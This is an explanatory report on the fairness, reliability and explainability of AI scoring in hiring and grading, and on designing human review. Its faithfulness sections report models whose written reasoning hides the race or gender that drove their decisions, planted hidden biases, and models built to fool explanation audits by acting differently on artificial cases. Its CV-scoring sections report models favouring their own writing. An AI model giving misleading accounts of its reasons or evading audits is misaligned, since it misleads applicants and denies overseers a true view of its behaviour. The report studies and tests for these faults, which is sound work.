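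Employers can reduce the problem by moving a small random group of applicants below the cut-off to the next stage and recording how they do. They can also test current staff, though they went through selection too. The problem is smaller in training because everyone on a course can take the next exercise, whatever their last score.

Most developers lack such data, so they often train a model to predict past decisions or ratings, which exist for every applicant. The answers a model learns to predict are called its labels. If past evaluators favoured one group without justification, the labels are biased, and a model that predicts them well will repeat the bias.

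### Label bias and rubric embeddings

Isley and colleagues measured this effect with 1,112 applications to the master's programme from the 2025–2026 admissions round. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as the truth and added a known amount of bias, raising men's scores and lowering women's by amounts that varied around an average b. They did this for values of b from 0 to 2.5 and trained models on the altered scores.

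To measure a model's bias, they made two versions of each application, one with a man's name, pronouns and other signs of gender, and one with a woman's. The bias is the average difference between the model's scores for the male and the female version. Under their assumptions it follows this formula:

bias = baseline bias + 2b × gender signal

The baseline bias is the bias the model would show if it had learned from the true scores. The factor 2b is the average advantage that the altered labels give men, whose scores rise by b while women's fall by b. The gender signal is the average difference between the two versions in the estimated probability that the applicant is a man. If the model's inputs reveal nothing about gender, the gender signal is zero and biased labels of this kind add no bias to the model.

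Common text-processing methods reveal a great deal about gender. Isley and colleagues first turned the applications into text embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes so that similar texts get similar numbers. They left gender out of the data, but the gender signal was still 0.91. The baseline bias was −0.64, a slight advantage for women. With b = 1, the formula gives −0.64 + 2 × 0.91 = 1.18 points in favour of men.

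If the programme admitted the top 20% by predicted score, women's share of the class dropped to almost zero at b = 2.5. The quality of the class, measured by the officers' original scores, also fell, because the model ranked weaker men above stronger women.

Replacing names, pronouns and similar clues with neutral words only partly hid gender in the text. A model trained to recognise gender from the original embeddings achieved an AUC of 99.6%. AUC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman, so guessing gives 50%. After the replacements, the AUC was still 81.3%, because subtler patterns in the writing remained.

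A rubric embedding instead describes each application only by its values on criteria that experts consider relevant. Isley and colleagues had a language model fill in the 396 features developed with the admissions staff, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of a recommendation. From these features, a model could predict gender with an AUC of only 61.7%. At every value of b, the scoring models built on them showed almost no bias between male and female versions and selected the most gender-balanced classes, with the highest average original scores.

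Two other remedies did worse. Making the embeddings statistically unrelated to gender pushes the admitted class towards the same gender balance as the applicants, even if one group is better qualified. Averaging the predictions for the male and female versions removed the measured bias but penalised women. The text model had slightly favoured women even with unaltered labels, probably because gender was a proxy for relevant information that the embeddings had missed. After controlling for the rubric features, the researchers found no significant gap between the officers' scores for men and women.

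The approach has limits, several of which Isley and colleagues discuss. Building the rubric took a lot of time and expert knowledge. Leaving out group membership also prevents its use where that may be justified, as in some medical decisions. And a rubric cannot stop biased labels from distorting the weights on legitimate criteria. When the researchers simulated labels that favoured economics, business and engineering graduates, most of whom were men, the rubric models still treated male and female versions alike, but the quality of the admitted class fell as the labels favoured those graduates more. Because the rubric included applicants' subjects, the models could learn to overvalue the favoured ones.

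The evidence comes from one programme, which suited the method because officers produced the "true" scores with the same guide from which the rubric came. The rubric therefore contained nearly everything that had shaped those scores. On the selected applicants' earlier grades and admission-test results, the rubric models did well but were not always the best. An employer whose managers cannot say what they look for would probably benefit less.

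### Scoring the same CV again

Reliability is easier to test than bias, since anyone can submit the same CV twice. In early 2026, the campaign group Privacy International tried two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, for *Humanless Resources?* (2026). Its staff created ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, and applied to each listing with the same CV.

Talenteria scored the same legal officer CV between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist CV between 1.9 and 3.3. Manatal was more consistent and gave eight of the ten technologist applications the same score, 28%. In a later round, described in Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), the team set Talenteria to reject scores below 6, a threshold that falls within the legal officer's range. The filter also worked inconsistently, rejecting two technologist applications that scored 2.83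 but not others with the same score.

The platforms gave written summaries of each candidate but did not show how they calculated a match score from a CV. When the testers added a requirement on Manatal for at least one United Nations language, a candidate's match rose from 60% to 70%, although the CVs named no language qualifications. If the platform had shown a separate score for each criterion, a recruiter could have seen which score had changed and asked what evidence supported it.

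Talenteria (2026) replied that the test used a free trial with older models. It said that the old version used broad categories such as "skills" by default, while the current one extracts specific requirements from each job description and lets recruiters override scores. That is a step towards scores that people can inspect, but the criteria still come from an advertisement, and a recruiter needs to check that the advertisement describes the job.

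Talenteria also releases a new version about once a month. A change of model can raise or lower everyone's scores. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), GPT-5.1 gave CVs higher average scores for content, structure and language than GPT-5.2 did. If an update arrives while applications are open, the employer should rescore all applicants with the same version before comparing them.

Privacy International's test involved two people's CVs and two jobs, so it shows that large differences occur but not how often. Chen and Xiao ran a larger test of a related fault, inventing 102 candidates and writing each one's CV in five ways with the same qualifications. They had small open language models score every CV and compared the candidates in pairs. Changing the presentation altered 28.5% to 45.6% of the pairwise results, depending on the model. In the one model they examined more closely, damaged layout caused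 the most changes.

These rates need careful interpretation because about a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified candidates, where a tiny change in score is enough to turn a tie into a preference. The models were also far smaller than the best available in late 2026. But stability alone would be a poor goal. With simple keyword matching, only about 5% of results changed, yet it picked the stronger candidate less than half the time. A team should therefore test its system both with identical or reworded CVs, which ought to score the same, and with pairs in which one candidate is clearly better.

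Castleman and colleagues ran the second kind of test with stronger models. They generated pairs of CVs in which one candidate had one, two or three more relevant qualifications than the other. When the better candidate had three more, most models chose that candidate more than 95% of the time. When the better candidate had only one more, GPT-5 chose correctly in 83% to 90% of pairs and Llama 3.3 70B in no more than half. Most errors were refusals to choose, which do less harm than a wrong choice if a person then reads both CVs.

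### Language models that prefer their own writing

Applicants now use language models to write the CVs that other language models score. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tests whether a model favours its own writing. The researchers took 2,245 CVs written by people before such tools were common, and used several models to write a new opening summary for each from the rest of the CV. A model then compared two summaries of the same person, one written by a human and one by the model itself, and picked the stronger.

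After statistical controls for writing quality, the larger models showed a self-preference of 67% to 82%, measured as the probability of choosing the model's own text minus the probability of choosing the human's. GPT-4o's score of 82% means it would pick its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Candidates whose summaries came from the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written summaries.

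The name "self-preference" may be too narrow, because part of the effect could be a preference for the style of AI-written text in general. When models compared their own summaries with those of other models, the results were mixed, and GPT-4o tended to choose DeepSeek-V3's text over its own. Privacy International similarly found that CVs written by ChatGPT outscored the testers' own on both platforms, although one ChatGPT CV still contained the placeholder "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]". The ChatGPT CVs also reused wording from the job advertisement, so keyword matching may explain their scores.

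Two simple measures reduced self-preference. Telling the model to ignore who wrote the text cut GPT-4o's self-preference from 82% to 61% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 79% to 30%. Letting two small models with little self-preference vote alongside the main one reduced these figures to 30% and 23%. The remaining bias is still sizeable, and letting two weak models outvote a strong one may make the system worse at recognising good candidates.

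The models in this experiment are now old, and they were given only the summaries and no criteria. Criteria that require facts from the work history should reduce the effect of style on scores, since polishing a summary does not add years of experience. Xu and colleagues did not test this, but an employer can do so by having a model rewrite a sample of CVs without changing the facts and checking which criterion scores change.

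### Does an interpretable score cost accuracy?

Many developers assume that a model people can read must predict less well. Results from essay grading suggest that the price is often small. Chaudhary and colleagues compared four networks with and without the eight-criterion bottleneck:

| Network | Accuracy without criteria | Accuracy with criteria |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.7% | 81.1% |
| RoBERTa | 80.7% | 79.4% |
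| GPT-2 | 78.1% | 79.0% |
| LSTM | 79.4% | 80.2% |

With criteria, accuracy rose slightly in three cases and fell in one. But three of the four did slightly worse on a measure that weights rare and common grades equally. A system can therefore look just as accurate overall while doing worse on essays with rare grades.

Zhao and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models with five networks and three sets of answers, making fifteen comparisons. A basic concept bottleneck beat the ordinary network in seven, lost in six and tied in two. Their improved version beat the ordinary network in fourteen. The bottleneck models learned from criterion scores as well as grades, which may account for part of the gain. Some designs failed, including an earlier concept model that gave nearly every answer the most common grade, whichever network it used.

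Even the improved model's criterion scores matched the reference labels in only 64% to 76% of cases when it used RoBERTa. A grade can be right while several of its criterion scores are wrong, and a student who uses those scores as feedback would then work on the wrong things.

The answer also depends on which scores are used to measure accuracy. Isley and colleagues compared models built on rubric features, text embeddings or both. The models with text embeddings predicted the biased scores better, because they could detect gender and use it. The rubric-only models predicted the original scores most accurately. An employer that compares two products on its own past decisions could therefore choose the less accurate one. For a fairer comparison, several assessors could score a sample of applications afresh, without seeing names or the earlier decisions.

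## Explaining a score and testing whether the explanation is true

When a score comes from a calculation that nobody can read, its users depend on post hoc explanations. Faithfulness is how far an explanation reports what really drove the output. Four kinds of explanation are common:

| Explanation | What goes in | What the software computes | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | One applicant's features and a baseline for comparison | Each feature's share of the difference from the baseline | "Finding the fault +14, clear explanation +10" |
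| Counterfactual explanation | One applicant's features and the result they wanted | The smallest change that gives that result | "With a clear explanation, you would have passed" |
| Highlighted evidence | A text or recording and its score | How much each passage affects the score, or which passages a model picks out | Coloured words or marked moments |
| Written rationale | The evidence and a request for reasons | Likely words, one after another | A paragraph of reasons |

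### Sharing out the points

Suppose a model scores a technician's interview. A is 1 if the applicant finds the fault and 0 if not, and B is 1 if the applicant explains it clearly and 0 if not. The model computes:

score = 50 + 10A + 6B + 8AB

The last term adds 8 points only when the applicant does both. Anyone can read this formula, so it is a good check on an attribution method. An applicant who does both scores 74, which is 24 points above the baseline of 50, and the method needs a rule for dividing the 8 joint points.

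Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. The method adds the features one at a time in every possible order, records how many points each brings, and takes the average:

| Order | Points from A | Points from B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 10 (from 50 to 60) | 14 (from 60 to 74) |
| B first, then A | 18 (from 56 to 74) | 6 (from 50 to 56) |
| **Average** | **14** | **10** |

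For any number of features n, the share of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's score using only those features. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, this fraction is always ½, so A gets ½ × 10 + ½ × 18 = 14.

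Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, attribute the popularity of Shapley values to three properties that no other way of dividing a total combines. Equal contributors get equal shares, a feature that never changes the score gets nothing, and when two games are combined, each contributor's share is the sum of its shares in the two. Kumar and colleagues doubt that the last property means much for explaining a model.

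Without B, the applicant would have scored 60, though a recruiter who sees "+10" next to B may think the score would have been 64. Without A, it would have been 56. If the cut-off is 70, losing either feature fails the applicant, so a counterfactual explanation treats A and B alike, while the attribution ranks A higher. Both are correct, because the attribution describes how the points divide and the counterfactual describes what would have changed the decision.

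### The choice of baseline

The split of 14 and 10 comes from comparing the applicant with someone who did neither task. Suppose that half of all applicants find the fault, half explain it clearly, and the two are independent. The average score is then 60, and compared with that average, the applicant gets 8 points for A and 6 for B. Compared with someone who found the fault but explained it badly, who also scores 60, the applicant gets no points for A and 14 for B.

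Sarpong and Commey's survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), reports that in Integrated Gradients, a widely used method, replacing a baseline of zeros with one of averages can reverse the sign of most features' attributions. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) cites advice from Google to use a single baseline only when it is an informative reference. In hiring, that baseline could be the borderline candidate the panel describes when it sets the cut-off, since a recruiter mostly wants to know what put an applicant above or below that line.

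A badly chosen baseline can also hide what an applicant lacks. An applicant who finds the fault (A) but doesn't explain it clearly (B) scores 60 and fails. If the baseline is a person who did neither, A gets 10 points and B gets 0, even though the applicant needed a clear explanation to pass.

### Features that occur together

Suppose half of all applicants do both tasks and half do neither, so the average score is 62. To find A's contribution, the method needs a score for someone whose B is unknown. An interventional method fills in B using values from all applicants, while a conditional method uses only applicants who have the same value of A. For the applicant with 74, the interventional method gives 7 points to A and 5 to B, and the conditional method gives 6 to each.

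The interventional method has to score applicants who find the fault without explaining it clearly, and no such applicants exist. The model has never learned from a case like that, so its output may be meaningless. Kumar and colleagues describe how other researchers exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated on realistic cases but behaved differently on the artificial ones, so the explanations looked fair.

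The conditional method avoids impossible applicants but can give credit to features the model ignores. If graduation year closely follows years of experience, graduation year gets some of the credit even when the model uses only experience. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that this can reveal hidden dependencies, whereas the interventional method describes the model's own formula. A compliance officer looking for stand-ins for age may want the conditional method, while a system owner who wants to know what the model uses needs the interventional one.

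Even storing a feature twice changes how the points are divided. In the earlier example with independent features and an average of 60, adding a second copy of B leaves every score unchanged, but the conditional method then gives A 8.3 points instead of 8 and lists B as two entries of 2.8 instead of one of 6. A reader could easily conclude that clear explanation hardly counts.

With so many choices, different methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. Developers should therefore state the method, the baseline and the treatment of missing features next to any attribution, so that readers can tell whether two explanations conflict or measure different things.

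### The smallest change that alters the result

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) defines a counterfactual explanation as one that holds everything constant except the values it names. Software searches for the smallest change that alters the result. An employer can give an applicant this explanation without disclosing the model or expecting the applicant to understand it.

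Which change counts as "smallest" depends on a scale that somebody has to choose. To decide whether a certificate or six more months of experience is the smaller change, the software needs a way to compare them, and the data cannot supply one that suits every applicant. Following the advice can also backfire, as Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) explain in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. Suppose a lender tells someone to increase their income, so they move to a better-paid job. The move resets their length of employment, which the model also counts, and the lender refuses them again. The advice can also become outdated if the lender changes the model before the person reapplies.

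Sometimes no single feature is decisive. With a cut-off of 55, the applicant with 74 would still pass if either A or B were missing, and would fail only if both were. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons. It finds that necessary reasons are short and informative but may not exist, while sufficient reasons always exist but there may be very many of them.

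A counterfactual explanation is also poor evidence that a decision was fair. If changing an applicant's race would change the result, the decision depended on race. But the decision may still have depended on race even if a counterfactual doesn't change it, because each counterfactual covers only some of the factors that mattered.

### Highlighted passages and written reasons

Some software chooses which passages to highlight by deleting each one in turn and checking whether the score changes. This method misses repeated evidence. If a CV mentions the same licence twice, deleting either mention leaves the score unchanged, so neither is highlighted. Highlights on a surgeon's video can miss a repeated fault for the same reason.

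Reviewers tend to trust a highlight that falls on something relevant, but its relevance shows only that it is plausible. Sarpong and Commey warn that developers make the same mistake when they score an explanation method by comparing its highlights with passages that people marked. If the model relied on the CV's layout, a method that highlights the work history would do well on that comparison and still be unfaithful.

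Written rationales are the easiest explanations to read, but they are also the hardest to trace back to what produced the score. A language model can write its reasons after making a decision, or it can first reason step by step, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Reasoning before the answer can affect the answer, but the written steps may leave out other things that affected it.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two faults in explanations. An incomplete explanation leaves out something that influenced the answer, and an unsound one includes something that did not. The paper illustrates incompleteness with an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job. The model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed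 nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often attributed the choice to age and skills, but never to gender.

### Five ways to test an explanation

One way to test an explanation is to delete or alter the evidence it cites. Suppose a model gives an answer 4 for clarity and cites one sentence. The tester removes that sentence and scores the answer again, then restores it and removes a different sentence of similar length. If both deletions lower the score equally, the cited sentence mattered no more than the other one. Deletion can also leave a kind of text the model has rarely seen, and the score may fall for that reason alone. A tester can instead retrain the model without the supposedly important features and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random ones, though this takes more computation.

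When a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate is missing information, a tester can add that information and see whether the choice changes. Rastogi (2026) tried this in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, using small open language models that chose among short profiles of films and people. A model might reject a film because its profile did not mention the director's death, for example. Rastogi added a sentence with the missing fact, or an irrelevant one of similar length, and asked again. In one group of three models, among cases where only one of the two sentences changed the choice, the missing fact did so about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. A second group of three models showed no clear effect, perhaps because the sample was too small.

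Rastogi also found that adding an irrelevant sentence changed the model's choice more often when the sentence was added to a profile the model had criticised than to one it had not mentioned. Without that control, some of the effect would have looked like proof that the stated reasons were true. A simpler check is to search the profile for the fact the model said was missing. In about 32% of specific complaints, the fact was already there. An employer can check a rationale such as "no supervisory experience" the same way, by searching the CV.

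A tester can check an explanation by changing an irrelevant attribute, such as the applicant's name, and keeping the qualifications the same. If the score changes and the explanation does not mention the name, the explanation is incomplete. The test needs many pairs of applications, because a single changed decision may be due to chance. If 40 applicants pass only under the first name and 12 only under the second, chance is an unlikely cause, but 26 and 26 would suggest chance.

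In a **repeat-run test**, the tester submits the same input several times and records how much the score and the explanation vary. Any effect in the other tests has to exceed this variation to count. Rastogi set the models to always output the most likely word, and none of 1,264 repeats with unedited input changed the models' choice. Many products add some randomness, so their owners cannot assume their results are as stable. If the score stays at 48 while the main reason changes from run to run, a reviewer should not rely on any single version of the explanation.

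**Developers can test an explanation method on a model whose rule they already know.** For example, they can train a model on answers in which a meaningless word always goes with a high score, confirm that the model uses the word, and check whether the method picks it out. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used planted biases to check software that searches for influences missing from a model's reasoning. The researchers instructed a language model to favour or disfavour 20 characteristics, either openly or while hiding this from its reasoning. The software found 85% of the hidden biases and correctly excluded all of the open ones.

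A related check replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers. The explanation should then change substantially, because the random weights contain nothing learned from the training data. Sarpong and Commey report that guided backpropagation, a method for marking important parts of images, failed this check.

**Predict the next case.** A faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do with a similar person. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, including employees who might leave their company. Other models had to predict the answer to the second case, with and without the explanation of the first. The measure of success was:

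gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise predictors' accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. The models' own explanations produced gains of 11% to 37% and helped more than explanations written by other models. A model's written explanations therefore contain information about its behaviour. But 5% to 15% of the models' explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the second case wrong.

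No single test is enough to show that an explanation is true, because an explanation method can rank highest on one measure of faithfulness and lowest on another. An explanation can also help with most predictions and still leave out a legally important factor, as happened in the best-known hiring experiment of this kind.

### Same CV, different name

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models 111 information technology CVs. They changed names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate, and asked the models whether to interview each one. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. When the prompts had little other context, these instructions seemed to work, and racial gaps in interview rates stayed below 2 percentage points in the four open models.

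The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company culture from Meta's or General Motors' careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. These figures are averages over the four instructions, and the gaps for some individual combinations reached 15 points.

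Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. With Meta's description and a plain yes or no answer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but returned when the prompt specified the top 10%. Deleting Meta's statements about diversity made little difference, so those statements do not explain the direction of the bias.

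The models' written reasoning showed none of this. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it in the conditions with significant bias, and found no case of a model giving race or gender as a reason. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet's longer reasoning in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 CVs, changing the name and pronouns changed the decision, but the reasoning never cited race or gender.

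In one pair, the CV described a military IT specialist with about 20 years of experience. When the candidate was named Tamika Williams, the model called the skills transferable and recommended an interview, but when the name was Todd Baker, it treated the military background and the lack of modern technology as grounds for rejection. Both rationales mention the same strengths and much the same weaknesses. The fault is visible only when they are compared, so a recruiter who saw just one would have had little reason to object.

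### Removing the influence instead of explaining it

Karvonen and Marks reduced the bias by editing the models' activations, the lists of numbers with which a network represents text internally. They ran each model on artificial texts that differed in race or gender and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gave a direction, u, along which the model separates the groups. They scaled u to length 1 and calculated b, the midpoint between the groups on that direction. While the model read a CV, they changed every activation v to:

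v′ = v − (v·u − b) × u

The product v·u measures how far the activation lies along the direction. If one group averages 3 and the other −1, then b is 1, and activations at 2.5 and −0.5 both move to 1. The model can then no longer use that direction to distinguish the groups, and the rest of the activation is unchanged. The researchers did this for race and gender in every layer and at every word.

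In the open models they edited, gaps always fell below 2.5 percentage points and usually below 1. The edit also worked when the clue to race was a college affiliation, although the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction. Deleting names would not have removed that clue.

The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by between 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. It also changed how many people passed. In one realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0% and Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%, so an employer would have to recheck its cut-off after the edit. The experiments lacked detailed job descriptions and covered only two racial groups and two genders.

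Editing activations requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models rarely have. Luo and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need this access. One model answers and explains its answer, a second removes from the input everything the explanation did not credit, and the first then answers again using only the edited input. In a test with planted hints, the correlation between what influenced the answers and what the explanations credited rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for one small model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another. In hiring, though, the method could also delete a real qualification that the first explanation omitted, so a reviewer should see what was removed.

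### What newer models do

In 2026, Arcuschin and colleagues used the same CVs to test seven models that reasoned before answering. They counted an influence as unmentioned if the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. Five models had unmentioned biases in favour of women, and five in favour of candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black people. Most of these effects were about 3 to 5 percentage points, smaller than in the earlier study.

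Models also differed in how much their answers disclosed. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, and GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6%. A reviewer can question a factor that Grok mentions, but mentioning it does not remove the bias.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) found small gaps or none in most newer models. Of the 14 models tested, only GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White candidates. The others favoured Black candidates by up to 3 points or showed no clear gap, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap on race or gender. But the prompts were short, asked for a one-word answer and did not describe the company's culture, and Karvonen and Marks found that bare prompts can hide a bias. The newest model tested dates from April 2026, so an employer using a later one has to run its own test.

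Telling a model to be neutral still does not reliably make it neutral. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Serena A., 2026) found that five models favoured women on Japanese CVs and that instructing them to ignore gender made no meaningful difference.

The direction of a bias can also depend on what the model is asked to produce. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs. Average estimates were 1% to 3% higher for the male versions in every combination of model and recruiter role. The versions also differed in stereotyped wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, which accounted for part of the gap. A system owner who tests only interview decisions could therefore miss a bias against women in the salaries the same model suggests.

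### When to explain and when to rebuild

A post hoc explanation is good enough if it directs a person to evidence that they then check themselves, it has passed these tests on the current model with realistic prompts, and a wrong explanation would be easy to correct. Highlighting a moment in a trainee's recording for an instructor can meet all three conditions. The instructor watches the moment, and if the highlight is wrong, the trainee loses a few minutes.

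The owner should rebuild the score if a decision is hard to reverse and the explanation fails a test, or if someone has to rely on the explanation without being able to check it. If 5% to 15% of explanations were badly misleading in hiring too, 50 to 150 of every 1,000 rejected applicants would get the wrong idea of what the model does. To rebuild the score, the owner removes information unrelated to the job, scores each criterion separately, and combines the scores in a sum that people can read. If a language model still scores the criteria, the owner has to run the same tests on each criterion.

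An explanation of a single result is not enough to show whether race, gender or another irrelevant attribute affected the scores. The model's owner has to compare the scores of many pairs of applications that differ only in that attribute. If the scores differ systematically, the owner has to fix or replace the model, however reasonable its explanations sound.

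## Designing the screen on which people review scores

Even a well-built score will be wrong about some people, and the review screen gives a recruiter, assessor or instructor a chance to notice the error. The screen's designer decides whose files appear there, what the reviewer sees first and what happens when the reviewer disagrees with a score. Nearly every safeguard adds to what reviewers must read, and they have little time for reading.

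### Which cases go to a person

| Rule for sending a case to a person | What speaks for it | What it costs or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Every case | Nobody gets a result without a human reading | The most time, and hurried reading |
| Scores near the cut-off | A small error there changes the result | Large errors far from the cut-off |
| Scores with low confidence | Finds many errors with little reading | Errors the system rates as safe |
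| Human and machine scores that differ by a set amount | Catches slips by either | Someone has to score every case first |
| Every low score | Protects people from a wrong rejection | People who passed wrongly |
| A random sample | Shows how often unflagged scores are wrong | Most of the reading finds nothing |

If a careful reading takes five minutes, reading 1,000 applications takes 83 hours. Employers who promise that every application will be read carefully may find that this doesn't happen. In one of the hiring experiments in *Better Together* (2025), recruiters received thousands of applications and had to use shortcuts to filter them. Recruiters who had results from an AI interview could concentrate on the applicants who had passed it. Whether an application gets read then depends on the score, even though nobody chose that rule.

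Routing by confidence uses the system's own estimate of how likely its score is to be right to decide which answers a person should review. *CHiLLER* (2026), a system for grading short exam answers, sent 29 of 180 test answers to the teacher. These contained 9 of the 12 large errors, whereas a random 29 would have contained about two. The other three large errors were among the 151 answers that nobody reread. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) could leave 35% to 65% of answers to the machine, depending on the dataset, while keeping its agreement with human graders at a kappa of 0.80 or above.

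Someone has to set the confidence threshold above which answers are accepted unread. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), one setting accepted 62% of answers, of which 95% were correct. Out of 1,000 answers, people would read 380, and about 31 errors would pass unread. A threshold can also miss its target on new data. When a competing method was set for 97% accuracy, only 94.2% of the answers it accepted on new cases were correct, so the error rate was nearly twice what was intended.

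*Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes two ways to choose the threshold. One fixes the error rate the organisation will tolerate and finds the threshold that meets it on trial data. The other maximises Youden's index:

index = share of errors caught + share of sound scores left alone − 1

CHiLLER caught 9 of the 12 large errors (0.75) and did not flag 148 of the other 168 answers (0.88), which gives an index of 0.63. The index weights these two proportions equally, so an employer who thinks a wrong rejection is worse than five minutes of unnecessary review should send more cases to people than the index alone would justify.

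Some essay tests compare a human score directly with a machine score. For the GRE, a US admissions test for graduate school, one human rater and a program called e-rater each scored the essay. The human score stood unless the two differed by more than a set amount, in which case a second person scored the essay and the final score was the average of the two human scores. The program's score could therefore trigger another reading but never counted towards the final score. When Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, deliberately biased the program, the need for extra readings rose by 5% to 8%. The final scores agreed better with all-human scoring than before, presumably because more essays got a second human reader. Of the rules, this one protects best against a faulty machine, but it saves only the second reader's time.

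A rule can also target the more likely kind of error. *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* (2025) cites earlier evidence that AI graders mark correct work wrong more often than the reverse, so its filter sends every answer with a low machine score to a person. The equivalent in hiring is to have a person read every proposed rejection. That means a lot of reading when most applicants fail, and nobody checks the applicants the system wrongly favoured.

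Texas combines several rules to choose which written answers in its school tests go to people after automated scoring. In spring 2024 an automated engine scored 9.7 million answers, and about 28% went on to people, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. These were a random tenth, answers with unusual features and answers the engine scored with low confidence. The state needed fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers that year, down from about 6,000, The Texas Tribune (2024) reported.

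The Texas agency set the low-confidence limit at 10%, but about 16% of answers went to people under that rule, because the engine was retrained during the testing period and a flag from either version counted. Some flags also wasted effort. When the engine flagged an answer for unfamiliar vocabulary, human scorers gave it zero at least 97% of the time, so the agency may stop sending those answers to people.

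Routing scores to human reviewers can catch errors only in the scores it covers. The Texas Tribune reported that about 27,200 Texas students received extra credit in September 2026 after experts reread very short typed answers, none of which the automated engine had scored. The experts were looking for answers that deserved credit but did not fit the original marking rules, such as a misspelt word. A random sample for review should therefore include scores from simple rules as well as from AI.

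### Judging before seeing the score

The designer chooses whether reviewers see the system's score when they open a file. At Jobindex, a Danish recruitment agency described in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters see a list of recommended candidates first and then search for more themselves. This is quick, but the list may shape what they look for. In Texas, human scorers never see the engine's score, so the agency there can compare it with an independent judgement.

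An independent first judgement also makes the system's influence visible. If a recruiter sees "invite" and clicks "invite", nobody can tell whether the recruiter agreed with the advice or just followed it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that reliance shows only when the person's first decision differs from the advice. The person can then keep that decision or switch, and either choice can be right. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) also had people choose before they saw the recommendation, to isolate the AI's effect on the final decision.

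Asking for a judgement first is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people must think before accepting advice. The idea came from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt routine thinking, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). Other forms delay the advice or ask the user why it might be wrong.

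In the best-known test of cognitive forcing, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), it reduced overreliance more than simply adding explanations did. But people tended to perform better with designs they liked and trusted less, and the benefit went mostly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later experiment on judging the risk of violence in psychiatry, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused among 373 participants. The designs were least effective for people who dislike effortful thinking.

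Requiring reviewers to enter their own scores before they see the system's doesn't ensure that they think about them. A tired recruiter can enter a 3 for every criterion just to reveal the system's scores. Scoring first also uses up much of the time that the system was supposed to save. The extra time seems worth spending on decisions that are hard to reverse, such as a rejection near the cut-off. In routine training feedback, an instructor could score first in a random tenth of cases and start from the system's score in the rest.

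If the screen shows that a file was selected because it is "borderline", the reviewer knows roughly what the score is before judging the file. The designer should withhold the reason until the reviewer has recorded a first judgement, and mix in randomly chosen files so that reviewers can't infer the score from a file's presence in the queue.

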